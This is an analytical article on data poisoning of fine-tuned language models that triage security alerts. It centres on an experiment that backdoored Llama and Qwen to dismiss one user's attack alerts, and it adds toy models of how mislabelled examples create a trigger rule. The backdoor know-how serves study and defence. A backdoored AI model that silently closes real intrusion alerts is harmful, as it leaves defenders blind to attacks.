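# Data poisoning of fine-tuned language models in security alert triage

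## How a language model sorts security alerts, and what fine-tuning changes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and handles the alerts its security tools raise. Much of its daily work is alert triage, which means deciding whether to close each alert or pass it on for investigation. Language models now do part of this work. A model that reads an alert and gives a verdict, either alone or with repeated use of search tools, is called an investigator. Some teams fine-tune their investigator, training it further on past alerts so that its verdicts match those of their analysts. Fine-tuning can make the model much more accurate, but it also lets whoever supplies the examples influence which alerts the model dismisses. In data poisoning, someone adds examples that label attacks involving one user or machine as harmless, and the model learns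 to close real alerts about that user or machine too.

SOCs automate triage because of the volume of alerts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a small fraction point to real attacks. It cites academic work with a false-alarm rate approaching 99% and industry reports of 40–45%. The gap probably reflects what each survey counted as false as much as which companies it surveyed.

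### From sensor to verdict

In an invented but ordinary case, a laptop in an accounts department runs Mimikatz.exe, a well-known tool for pulling passwords out of Windows memory, under the login of an employee named Berg. The laptop's sensor, a program that records what runs there, matches the process against a detection rule and writes an alert. The alert is a structured record that lists the host, user, process name, command line, parent process (the one that started it), time and severity. The alert's source is the user, device or service it is about, in this case Berg's account. The record then goes to a central SIEM (security information and event management) system, where the team can search the logs of every machine.

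First-line triage comes next. An analyst or a model either closes the alert or escalates it to more senior staff. The decision depends on context, such as whether Berg logged in from the usual place and whether the laptop contacted an unfamiliar server a minute later. If an intruder is using Berg's account, the alert is a true positive, meaning that a real attack raised it. If Berg is a security tester who had permission, the alert is a false positive, even though the rule worked as designed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call such cases benign triggers in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Wei and colleagues sort the alerts that need no action into four kinds: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, faulty data, and insufficient evidence. Including the last kind is debatable, because it groups alerts that nobody could explain with harmless ones.

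The simplest investigator reads the record and answers. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov built a more elaborate one in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), which makes three separate calls to a language model. A fixed query first counts the events in the network logs and lists the most frequent signatures and addresses. In the first call, the model reads that overview and picks up to four prepared queries, with the option of writing one more, plus a keyword search of the text logs. In the second, it condenses the results into a summary. In the third, it sees only the summary, so anything left out cannot affect the verdict. It then returns malicious, benign, uncertain, or a request for another round, with a limit of two rounds.

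Depending on the SOC, a verdict may appear beside the alert as advice, move the alert up or down a queue, or close it with no human involved. Automatic closing saves the most labour, but it also makes a wrong verdict most damaging.

### Two errors with different costs

An investigator can err by escalating a harmless alert or by closing a real attack. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), who describe *REFINE*, a triage system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, note that a false positive left open waits in the human queue, while a missed threat may leave an intrusion running. A needless escalation is also easier to catch, because the analyst who opens the alert finds the mistake and corrects it. A closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, so the team may never learn that it missed an attack.

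Overall accuracy can hide how many attacks a model dismisses. Tsegai and colleagues tested language-model investigators on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack, so a program that closed every alert would have scored 82% while missing every attack alert. The false-dismissal rate, which is the share of true positives that the model calls benign, is more informative and can be computed overall or for a single source. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that the team used without fine-tuning, this rate ranged from 40.4% to 70.2% across five ways of organising the investigation. Empty searches accounted for some of the false dismissals. The best of the five dismissed 80% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 27.6% when at least one search returned something.

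Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar trade-off in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model removed 90% of the false positives, but also 31–44% of the attacks. These results come from one author's simulation, with more complete logs than most real networks have, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

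Chen and colleagues respond to the asymmetry by not trading the two errors against each other. Their system writes its triage instructions as a text document, revises them repeatedly, and accepts a version only if it misses no threat in a sample of 100 past alerts. It uses the most accurate of the accepted versions, or sends every alert to a human if none qualifies. On later alerts, the chosen instructions still missed nothing in three of four scenarios. In the fourth they caught 80.7% of the threats, so a perfect result on past alerts suggests but does not guarantee the same on later ones.

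### Fine-tuning on labelled alerts

A general language model comes with billions of numerical weights, which its developer set by training it on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of examples for one task. For triage, each example pairs the text of a past alert, *x*, with the label *y* that an analyst gave it, malicious or benign. The model reads *x* and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then computes the loss,

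−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

which is small if the model gave the analyst's label a high probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of examples. Over many batches the model picks up whichever features of the text predict the label.

The loss measures how closely the model's output matches the recorded label. Fine-tuning does not check whether that label is correct, or separate features an analyst would find relevant, such as a command line, from features that merely correlate with the label, such as a name.

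*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

A fine-tuned triage model outputs either a label alone or a chain of thought followed by a label. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, cut the output layer of a label-only model down to two tokens during training, one for benign and one for malicious. In a label-only model, the probability of the label token serves as a confidence score, so a team can close only the alerts that the model labels benign with a probability above some threshold. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a passage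 assessing the evidence, which an analyst can check. But the label's probability no longer works as a confidence score, because once the model has written that a detection is malicious, the label "malicious" is nearly certain to follow, whether the reasoning was good or bad.

### CrowdStrike's classifier

The security company CrowdStrike built and compared both designs on real alerts in July 2026. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) started from Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model whose weights NVIDIA publishes. They trained it on 388,336 human-labeled Windows detections collected over eight weeks from a large SOC. They used 59,162 detections from the next two weeks for validation, to choose settings, and 42,686 from the week after that for the final test. Each record holds the command line, the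 file path, the parent and grandparent processes, how common the file is, the suspected attack technique reported by the sensor, the severity and sometimes a note from a human threat hunter. The listed fields don't include the user name, though Windows file paths often contain it.

According to the paper, an analyst takes about an hour to review each detection. At that rate, the test week alone would have taken more than a thousand people working full time. Many of the labels therefore probably came from a quicker method.

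Training combined supervised fine-tuning with three other stages. First, an automated search improved the prompt. In the self-training stage, the model wrote out its reasoning on training detections, and the team used LoRA to fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to the human label. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer that matched the human label and 0 for anything else. Finally, the team trained a second copy of Nemotron as a calibrator, which reads the detection, the reasoning and the verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. With an untrained calibrator, the confidence scores clustered around 0.73, and the system could not close any detections at the required precision. Every stage depends on the human labels, so the additional training does not by itself correct for a wrong label.

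In one detection from the test set, the sensor had flagged PowerPoint for process injection, a technique for running code inside another program, and had killed the parent process. The model classified the activity as benign. Its stated reasons were that a standard Windows service had launched PowerPoint in a legitimate way, that the file was common both in this company and elsewhere, and that the detection mechanism had a recorded precision of zero. The calibrator gave the verdict a confidence of 0.99, high enough to close the alert automatically.

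The classifier's accuracy over the whole test week was 82.6%. For automatic closing, the more important measure is benign precision, the share of closed detections that really are harmless. The SOC's analysts had said they would be comfortable with 98%. Khanna and colleagues found the confidence threshold that met this target on the validation data and applied it unchanged to the test week, where precision was 90.8%. At that rate, 92 of every 1,000 closed detections are malicious, compared with the 20 the analysts had agreed to.

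Nobody had attacked the system. The paper attributes the fall to a difference between the two periods. The classifier's accuracy dropped by 4.4 points from the first to the second. Some of the fall may also have occurred because the team had picked the version of the calibrator that did best on the validation data.

The label-only model, which the team fine-tuned as a baseline, held up much better on this measure while closing far less:

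| At the threshold for automatic closing | Label only | Reasoning and calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Benign precision, validation | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| Benign precision, test | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Share of harmless detections closed, test | 21.8% | 64.8% |
| Malicious detections among 1,000 closed, test | 17 | 92 |
| Malicious detections closed per 1,000 harmless ones received, test | about 4 | about 66 |

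The last two rows follow from the paper's precision and recall figures. The reasoning system closed three times as many harmless detections, a gain of 43 percentage points that Khanna and colleagues stress and that would help an overloaded SOC. It also closed roughly seventeen times as many malicious detections, which a team that had agreed to 98% would want to know before choosing between the two systems.

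### Whether untuned models do as well

Khanna and colleagues also ran five general models, without fine-tuning, on 1,000 of the test detections. Accuracy ranged from 54.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The reported figures imply that about 39% of that sample was benign, so a program that always answered "malicious" would have scored about 61%. Opus 4.6 erred in the dangerous direction, calling about 700 of the 1,000 detections benign when about 320 of those were malicious.

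The main argument for fine-tuning is that the tuned 30-billion-parameter model beat much larger general models on this SOC's alerts. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect this: triage depends on an organisation's own priorities, habits and tolerance for risk, which a general model was never trained on.

The comparison has weak points, however. CrowdStrike was testing its own system, and Anthropic has released newer models since. The tuned model had also learned how this particular SOC labels alerts, so part of its lead comes from matching those habits, whether or not they are sound. Before reinforcement learning, the automated prompt search had produced instructions that reached 87.5% on the validation data without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning later reached almost the same accuracy, 87.7%, on a validation sample. The team reasonably discarded the instructions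 because they relied on hard numerical cut-offs, which gave analysts useless explanations and seemed likely to break. Still, the prompt search result makes the raw accuracy gain from fine-tuning less clear than the comparison with general models suggests.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026), an independent evaluation from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, suggests the opposite. It introduced a benchmark called SIABench. In the triage part, an untuned model receives a network alert, a recording of the traffic and a set of analysis tools, and must decide whether the alert is a true or a false positive. On the first set, which had 50 true and 50 false positives, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96% and the small GPT-4o-mini 75%.

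These samples are too small to give precise miss rates. GPT-5 missed two of the 50 true positives, which is compatible with a long-run false-dismissal rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The second set had 35 alerts, only five of them true positives. All four models caught four of the five, so the 95% interval for each model's miss rate runs from roughly 4% to 62%. SIABench's task also differed from CrowdStrike's. SIABench draws on public research datasets with clearly separated attack and normal traffic, and its models could search the evidence, whereas CrowdStrike's had only the record they were given.

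How a team organises the investigation can matter as much as which model it uses. Tsegai and colleagues took the same GPT-4.1 that had missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts and split the work among three roles. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Without fine-tuning, the false-dismissal rate fell to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent to analysts rose to 18.4%. A SOC therefore has alternatives to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning remains attractive where a team wants a smaller model that it can run on its own machines, or one that follows its own labelling standards. Fine-tuning is also how poisoned examples come to affect the model's weights.

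### Data poisoning, trigger and backdoor

Data poisoning means putting wrong or slanted examples into training data so that the model behaves as someone else wants. Suppose a SOC has 5,000 labelled alerts and an insider adds 100 more, all for real attacks from one backup server but labelled "benign". The training program treats them like any other example.

The trigger is the input feature that sets off the planted behaviour. Here it is the server's name in the source field. The model labels a password-stealing tool "benign" on that server and "malicious" on every other machine.

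A backdoor is the planted behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is present. The SOC tests its new model on alerts from other machines and finds that it works well. The model fails only when an attack comes from the backup server.

Karlsen and Eilertsen define poisoning broadly enough to include accidents. If analysts habitually close a noisy server's alerts unread, their labels can teach a model much the same rule without an attacker. Poisoning also differs from a trick that Canale tested, in which an attacker writes a cover story into a field the model reads. The cover story affects the alert that contains it but doesn't change the model's weights. A poisoned model keeps its backdoor wherever someone installs it, as did the two small open-weight models that Karlsen and Eilertsen trained to dismiss every malicious test alert from a single user.

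## The experiment that taught two models to dismiss one user's alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen, of the universities of Agder and Oslo in Norway, posted their five-page paper on 4 November 2025. They wanted to know how well poisoned data can plant a backdoor in an alert classifier while keeping its general accuracy high, and whether the method works on models of different sizes and designs. The published scores don't show whether the two models reacted to the invented user's name, Alice, or had stopped classifying any alerts as malicious.

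### A team picks the model with the better score

The experiment uses a fictional security team that monitors the IT systems of a critical infrastructure operator. The team does most of its work on the premises, both by preference and because of rules on where data may go. A local language model sorts the alerts, and only those it classifies as true positives go to the cloud, where the team has better tools and more data. About 90% of the alerts need no investigation. The team would rather check some extra false positives than miss a real attack.

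Suppose a security team tries out a model for a few months, and it cuts thousands of alerts to a few hundred while missing almost none of the true positives. The team then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model that scores higher on a security benchmark. Whoever fine-tuned that version had poisoned it to dismiss alerts containing a particular string, here the user name "Alice". An attacker who knows the string can work from Alice's account, and the alerts never reach the cloud tools that might have exposed the intrusion.

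The team spent months testing the old model, then accepted its replacement based on one benchmark score, partly because the two were versions of the same model. This part of the account is believable. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing model weights, and Karlsen and Eilertsen warn against blindly trusting a model there because of a high benchmark score.

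### Two visible fields and a wrong label

The alerts in the experiment are far simpler than those a SOC receives. Each has three fields: the name of the user it came from, a sentence of alert text, and a label, malicious or benign. A typical alert text names a suspicious process on an endpoint, such as Mimikatz.exe. The model has to predict the label from only the user's name and the sentence. CrowdStrike's classifier, by comparison, read command lines, file paths and parent processes.

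Karlsen and Eilertsen made a clean set of 1,000 alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, and used 90% for training and 10% for testing. They then made 200 malicious alerts from Alice, all labelled benign. They added 100 of these to the clean set to make a poisoned set of 1,100, which they split the same way. They kept the other 100 for a separate test of how often a model dismisses Alice's attacks.

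If that split was random, about 90 of Alice's mislabelled alerts were in the training part and about 10 in the test part. In the whole poisoned set, 950 of the 1,100 labels are "benign", and 100 of the 250 alerts that describe an attack have the wrong label.

The two models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which have roughly eight and four billion weights. Their output layers were cut down to two tokens, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious. The training program computed the loss only on this label, the last token in the text. After training, Karlsen and Eilertsen copied the learned weights for the two tokens back into the full output layer so that the finished model could run in ordinary software. They compared each model untuned, fine-tuned on the clean set, and fine-tuned on the poisoned set.

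Karlsen and Eilertsen describe both models as instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had already trained them to follow requests. But the copy of Llama they name is Unsloth's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B*, and Unsloth publishes the instruction-tuned version separately as *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*. If the name in the paper is correct, Llama had not been trained to answer questions before the experiment, and a poor score before fine-tuning would be unsurprising.

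### The scores

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: Alice's attacks dismissed | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen3 4B: Alice's attacks dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean set | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned set | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts on the validation alerts, and the dismissal rates come from the separate test on Alice's alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models look about 4.5 times better than the untuned ones, and that this apparent improvement hides "a complete, targeted failure".

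The clean-tuned models already dismissed many of Alice's attacks without being taught to. Karlsen and Eilertsen attribute Qwen's 71% to an "inherent difficulty with the target user's alerts" and suggest that some models may be more fragile and so easier to attack, which they say needs further study. A simpler explanation is that each clean-tuned model missed everyone's attacks at about the same rate. If 15% of the validation alerts were malicious, missing 20% of them would lower Llama's accuracy by 3 points, and missing 71% would lower Qwen's by 10.7. The clean Llama lost 4 points in total and the clean Qwen lost 14, so a few false alarms would account for the rest in both cases.

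On that explanation the clean Qwen was a poor detector whose 86% accuracy came mostly from the large number of benign alerts.

### A model that always answers "benign"

The poisoned models dismissed 100% of Alice's attacks and scored 82.7% on the clean set. A program that called every alert benign would also dismiss 100% of her attacks, and it would score about 85% on the clean set, so these two main results don't show that the models used her name.

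Researchers usually measure a backdoor by the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and the accuracy on clean samples, both defined in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). These measures work on a balanced test set, where a model that always gives the same answer is easy to notice because its accuracy is only 50%. With 85% of the alerts benign, a model that always answers "benign" appears to pass both checks.

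This kind of failure is plausible. Canale tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size, on simulated alerts without any fine-tuning or poisoning. It closed 84.4% of 186 attack alerts. In another test, with 83 alerts about four types of attack, it closed all 83. Canale also reported that the model closed 98.7% of the false positives, which shows that it was closing nearly everything. Without that figure, the result on the 83 alerts would have looked like a perfect backdoor for those four types.

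### Two scores that add up to 100

The scores give a more specific reason to suspect a constant answer. The untuned Qwen scored 17.3% and both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and these two figures add up to exactly 100%. This happens when one model always answers "malicious" and another always answers "benign" on the same alerts, because the first is right on all the malicious ones and the second on all the rest.

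The poisoned set's test part should have contained 110 alerts, of which 19 would be 17.3% and 91 would be 82.7%. A random split would put about 15 alerts labelled malicious in that part, and roughly one split in seven would put 19 or more there, so 19 is not unusual. Two other results also fit. The untuned models never called one of Alice's alerts benign, as expected if they called everything malicious. The two poisoned models got the same score, even though they differed in size and design and their clean versions scored 10 points apart.

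All of this is inferred from the published figures and does not prove a fault in the experiment. Some of the figures also do not fit a set of 110 alerts. The untuned Llama's 18.0% is impossible on a set of that size, because 19 correct answers give 17.3% and 20 give 18.2%. The whole-number scores of the clean models suggest a set of 100, but 17.3% and 82.7% are impossible with 100. A set of 150, which the paper does not describe, would fit all five scores, with 27, 26, 144, 129 and 124 correct answers.

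The inference doesn't depend on the exact number of alerts. With 150 alerts, the untuned Qwen would get 26 correct and the poisoned models 124, which still add up to the total. The untuned Llama, with 27 correct, could differ from a model that always answers "malicious" by as little as one alert.

### Whether untuned models behave this way

Untuned models often give the same answer to every input. *From Flows to Words* (2025), which tested language models on network traffic, lists "class collapse in zero-shot settings" (when the model sees no examples of the task) among their common failures on security data. GPT-4o-mini showed a milder bias in the same direction in the evaluation by Jajodia and colleagues. It recognised only 32 of 50 false positives in their first set and 14 of 30 in their second, and treated the others as real threats.

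Canale's untuned Qwen had the opposite bias, towards "benign", so the direction of the bias doesn't seem to be a fixed property of a model. It probably depends heavily on the prompt and the answer format. In the Alice experiment the answers were the digits "1" and "2", and an untuned model might well output one digit more often for reasons unrelated to the alert.

Another possibility is that the untuned models often gave no usable answer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways to fine-tune prompt-safety classifiers, scored an untuned 8-billion-parameter model's answers as wrong when they named neither of the two labels. Such answers made up between 0% and about 4% of the total on most of its test collections and 12% on one. Answers like these could have lowered the Llama and Qwen scores, and they would not have counted as dismissing Alice's alert. But their share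 would have to be far higher than 12% to bring accuracy below 20%, and if this were the explanation, the sum of exactly 100 would be a coincidence.

### Whether fine-tuning could have produced it

The best argument that the poisoned models did not give every alert the same answer is that the same training recipe worked on the clean set, where Llama learned to tell malicious from benign alerts with 96% accuracy. Adding 100 examples to 1,000 seems unlikely to erase that ability.

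Still, unbalanced training data pushes models towards the common answer. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) reports that language models trained on heavily unbalanced classes usually reached very high accuracy but a low AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. In one task, only 5% of the training examples were positive. The paper addressed this with a loss function that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. Karlsen and Eilertsen describe no such correction, and 86% of the labels in their poisoned set were "benign", compared with 85% in the clean set.

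The one-point change is small compared with the change among the alerts that describe attacks. In the clean set, all 150 of these were labelled "malicious", so a process name like Mimikatz.exe was a reliable sign of a malicious alert. In the poisoned set, 40% of them were labelled "benign". A model can resolve this contradiction once it has learned to use the user's name. Until then, it receives conflicting labels for what may be the same process name, which push it less strongly towards "malicious" than the clean labels did. Whether this was enough to make the models answer "benign" every time depends on the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, and the paper gives neither.

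A technical failure is also possible. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that LoRA fine-tuning produced useless classifiers when certain settings were left at their defaults. In one case, no layers matched the expected names, so the software attached no trainable matrices, gave no warning and trained only a randomly initialised output layer. Such an error would probably have spoiled the clean runs too, so it is a weak explanation for Llama. It is harder to dismiss for Qwen, whose clean version scored barely above 85%.

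### What a targeted backdoor should have scored

The two readings imply different scores. With a targeted backdoor, the model still classifies other users' alerts about as well as the clean version did and fails only on Alice's. The effect on the accuracy figure depends on whether the validation alerts included any of Alice's and, if so, whether a "benign" verdict on one of them counted as correct, which the paper leaves unclear.

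The table below gives the expected score for each case. It assumes 85 benign and 15 malicious alerts from the clean set, plus 10 of Alice's alerts in the cases that include them.

| | Clean alerts only | Alice's included, "benign" counted as correct | Alice's included, "benign" counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with a targeted backdoor | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| Qwen with a targeted backdoor | 86% | 87% | 78% |
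| Either model, always "benign" | 85% | 86% | 77% |
| Reported for both models | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |

In the left and middle columns, Llama's reported score is far below what a targeted backdoor predicts. It is also a few points below what a constant "benign" answer predicts, but chance could explain a gap that small in a set this size. In the right-hand column, the score falls about midway between the two predictions, so if Karlsen and Eilertsen scored Alice's alerts against their true labels, Llama's accuracy doesn't favour either reading. Qwen's score helps little in any column because the clean Qwen was already so close to a constant answer.

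The gap between the two models is stronger evidence. A targeted backdoor should have left Llama about 9 or 10 points ahead of Qwen however Alice's alerts were scored, but the reported gap is zero. Poisoning may have happened to level their scores by damaging Llama's general judgement much more than Qwen's, but two models that gave the same answer to every alert would always tie.

In the version with 110 alerts, 19 were labelled malicious and 91 benign. The poisoned Llama got 91 right, the same as the number of benign labels, so it must have raised one false alarm for every attack it caught. If it had caught all 19 attacks, it would also have flagged 19 benign alerts. That is hard to believe, since the poisoned examples all push towards "benign" and the clean Llama was wrong on only 4% of its alerts in total. If the poisoned Llama raised only about four false alarms, it caught about four attacks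 and dismissed the other 15, or 79%.

That calculation doesn't hold if the set included Alice's alerts with their true labels. Otherwise, it suggests that even a model that had not collapsed completely was missing most attacks from other users too.

### The number that would decide it

Karlsen and Eilertsen publish no confusion matrix, the small table that counts how many malicious and benign alerts received each verdict. Nor do they give the false-dismissal rate for malicious alerts from users other than Alice. That rate would settle most of the question. What the name contributes is the difference

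*d*(Alice) − *d*(others),

where *d* is the poisoned model's false-dismissal rate. The first term is 100%. If the poisoned Llama dismissed about 20% of other users' attacks, as its clean version appears to have done, the difference is 80 points and the model has a strong, targeted backdoor. If it dismissed all of them, the difference is zero and the name did nothing. A rate of 60% would mean that the poisoned examples had done two things at once, weakening the model against all attacks and tying a further part of the failure to Alice.

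Anyone who still has the models' verdicts on the validation set could check this in minutes. If a model caught even one attack from another user, that would show it doesn't give the same answer to every alert. Dismissing all 19 would be weaker evidence that it does, because that result is compatible with a true dismissal rate as low as 82%. Since the alerts are synthetic, it would be easy to make a few hundred more malicious ones under many different names. Giving the model Alice's alerts under those names would test the role of the name more directly.

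The team in the scenario would notice within a day if the model called everything benign, because the few hundred alerts that used to go on to the cloud would drop to none. A targeted backdoor would leave that flow looking normal. The danger that Karlsen and Eilertsen describe therefore depends on the poisoned model still catching other people's attacks, which their figures don't demonstrate. Better-controlled experiments do show that a user name can act as a trigger, so such an attack can work, even though this paper's evidence for it is inconclusive.

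### How far the experiment matches the scenario

The team in the scenario starts with an untuned model that has worked well for months, but the untuned models in the experiment scored below 20% on a task with two answers, where random guessing gives 50%. Reversing every verdict of the untuned Qwen would have given 82.7% accuracy, the same as the poisoned models, without any training. The 4.5-fold improvement is therefore relative to a model that no team would have deployed.

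The poisoned models were less accurate than their clean-tuned counterparts, by 13 points for Llama and 3 points for Qwen. A buyer choosing between the two Llama fine-tunes on accuracy alone would pick the clean one. The deception works only if the buyer has nothing better to compare the poisoned model with, or compares it only with the old model. It also works less well on a buyer who knows what share of alerts is benign. About 90% of alerts in the scenario's environment can be dismissed, so a program that closes every alert would score about 90%.

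The poisoned examples also made up a large share of the training data. Karlsen and Eilertsen write of "a limited number of poisoned examples", and 100 alerts is few in absolute terms, but it is 9% of the poisoned set, with two mislabelled attacks for every three correctly labelled ones. The research they cite in support concerns much smaller shares. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), from the Oxford research group OATML, reports that the same small number of documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model trained on over 20 times more data. The Alice experiment tested only one number of poisoned examples and one set size, so it can't show whether fewer examples would have been enough or whether the same 100 would still work among 100,000 clean alerts.

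It is also unclear how much the results would change if the experiment were repeated. Karlsen and Eilertsen report one score per model and training set, with no repeat runs. Fine-tuning results can depend on random choices, such as the order of the examples. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, ten LoRA runs that differed only in the random seed gave balanced accuracies from 75.5% to 80.6% on the same task. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so a constant answer gets 50%.) A spread of five points would not explain the 80-point rise in Llama's dismissal of Alice's alerts, but it could easily account for the three-point difference between the clean and poisoned Qwen.

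The test alerts may also have been very close to the training alerts. The alerts in Alice's set share a name, structure and label, and differ mainly in the process they mention. The paper doesn't report how many process names there were. If there were only a few, some test alerts may have repeated training alerts word for word, and the 100% result would partly measure memorization. A real intruder on Alice's account would cause many kinds of alert, from logins to network traffic, but the experiment tested only suspicious-process alerts.

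The experiments tested single verdicts on single alerts, although the paper also diagrams an agentic investigation loop in which the language model is one part of a larger process. In the three-call design by Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, a backdoor could do more harm by affecting the search as well as the verdict, or less if the summary omits the user's name. The Alice experiment did not test either possibility.

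Karlsen and Eilertsen call the work an early investigation and acknowledge that its main limitation is the simplified, synthetic dataset, in which every alert had the same structure to isolate the effect of the poisoned data. Real logs have many formats and much more noise. They propose repeating the study on real security logs and running a poisoned model inside a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system, which many SOCs use to act on alerts automatically. They also suggest studying "sleeper agents", models or data that would pass a test for the bias and misbehave only after a code word. They do not discuss the lack of a reported rate for other users or the possibility that the models always gave the same answer.

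### What the experiment does establish

After training on the poisoned data, both models dismissed all 100 of Alice's test attacks. When trained on correct labels with what appears to be the same method, Llama dismissed 20 of them and Qwen dismissed 71. Differences this large are far beyond what chance in the choice of test alerts could produce. The Llama result is stronger because its clean version was a competent classifier. Qwen dismissed most of the attacks even after training on correct labels, so at most 29 percentage points of its dismissal rate can be due to the poison.

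This holds whether or not the name acted as a trigger. In one case the mislabelled examples taught Llama to ignore a single user's attacks, and in the other they made a previously working classifier ignore everyone's. A SOC would want to keep such examples out of its training data in both cases, but the defences differ. Checking the overall false-dismissal rate would catch the general failure but could easily miss the targeted one, since one user may account for a tiny fraction of all alerts.

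Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that validation has to go beyond accuracy metrics. Their results support this conclusion, perhaps also in a way they did not intend.

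## How mislabelled examples become a rule about one source, and how many it takes

The model learns a rule about Alice from her mislabelled attacks because similar attacks from other users in the training set are labelled correctly. Researchers disagree about how many wrong labels this takes and whether their number or their share of the data matters more.

### What one wrong label does

With only two possible labels, as in the experiment by Karlsen and Eilertsen, the model's verdict comes down to a single score *z*, which is above zero when the model leans towards "benign":

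*p*(benign) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

If an example is labelled "benign", the loss is −log *p*(benign), so gradient descent raises *z* in proportion to 1 − *p*(benign). If the label is "malicious", it lowers *z* in proportion to *p*(benign).

Suppose a competent model reads an alert about Mimikatz.exe on Alice's machine and gives it a 5% chance of being benign. Training on the alert with the right label pushes that probability down with a strength of 0.05, because the model is already nearly right, while training with the wrong label pushes it up with a strength of 0.95. One mislabelled attack therefore pushes as hard as 19 correctly labelled ones that the model already recognises. A large clean data set protects less than its size suggests, partly because clean examples have little effect once the model has learned them.

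The push changes every weight that contributed to the score, including those that respond to the process name and those that respond to "Alice". A model with just two weights, one for the process and one for the name, illustrates the effect. Their sum is *z*. The process weight starts at −3 and the name weight at 0, so an attack from anyone has a 5% chance of being called benign. Training alternates between a mislabelled attack from Alice and a correctly labelled attack from Berg that involves the same process, and each alert moves its weights by the full strength of the push.

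Alice's alert raises both weights. Berg's alert brings the process weight back down but doesn't change the name weight, because the alert doesn't contain Alice's name. After three such pairs, the model gives Alice's attacks a 69% chance of being benign and Berg's 20%. After ten pairs, the figures are 87% and 17%, with Berg's peaking at about 21% before falling. In this small example, the wrong labels first weaken the model against everyone, and the exception for Alice becomes clear only later. If a real model behaves similarly, stopping training early could leave it missing attacks from all users.

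### Two rules that fit the same labels

At least two rules fit the mislabelled alerts: "alerts like this are benign" and "alerts like this from Alice are benign". Only contrast examples contradict the broader rule. These are correctly labelled attacks of the same kind that lack the trigger, which here means they come from other users. The Alice data set had 150 of them alongside its 100 poisoned alerts, so its labels favoured the narrow rule, but the published scores don't show which rule the models learned.

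A small ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to data while penalising large weights, shows how contrast examples shift the balance. It predicts the model's verdict on a malicious alert, coded as 1 for "benign" (dismissed) and 0 for "malicious". The task weight *a* applies to every malicious alert, and the trigger weight *b* applies only to Alice's. The prediction is therefore *a* + *b* for Alice's malicious alerts and *a* for everyone else's. Both weights are zero before training, so the model dismisses nothing.

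With 100 poisoned examples, 150 contrast examples and a penalty of 10, the regression minimises

100(1 − *a* − *b*)² + 150*a*² + 10(*a*² + *b*²).

The first term measures the error on Alice's alerts, the second the error on other users' alerts, and the third keeps the weights small. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each weight is zero, which gives two equations:

160*a* = 100(1 − *a* − *b*)

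10*b* = 100(1 − *a* − *b*)

The right-hand sides are equal, so *b* = 16*a*. Putting this into the first equation gives 1,860*a* = 100, and so *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.86. Without contrast examples, the 160 in the first equation becomes 10. The two weights are then equal, and both come to 10/21, or 0.48. For any number of poisoned examples *n*ₚ and contrast examples *n*꜀, the trigger weight is

*b* = 1 / (1 + 10/*n*ₚ + 10/(10 + *n*꜀)).

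| Contrast examples | Other users' attacks dismissed (*a*) | Trigger weight (*b*) | Alice's attacks dismissed (*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

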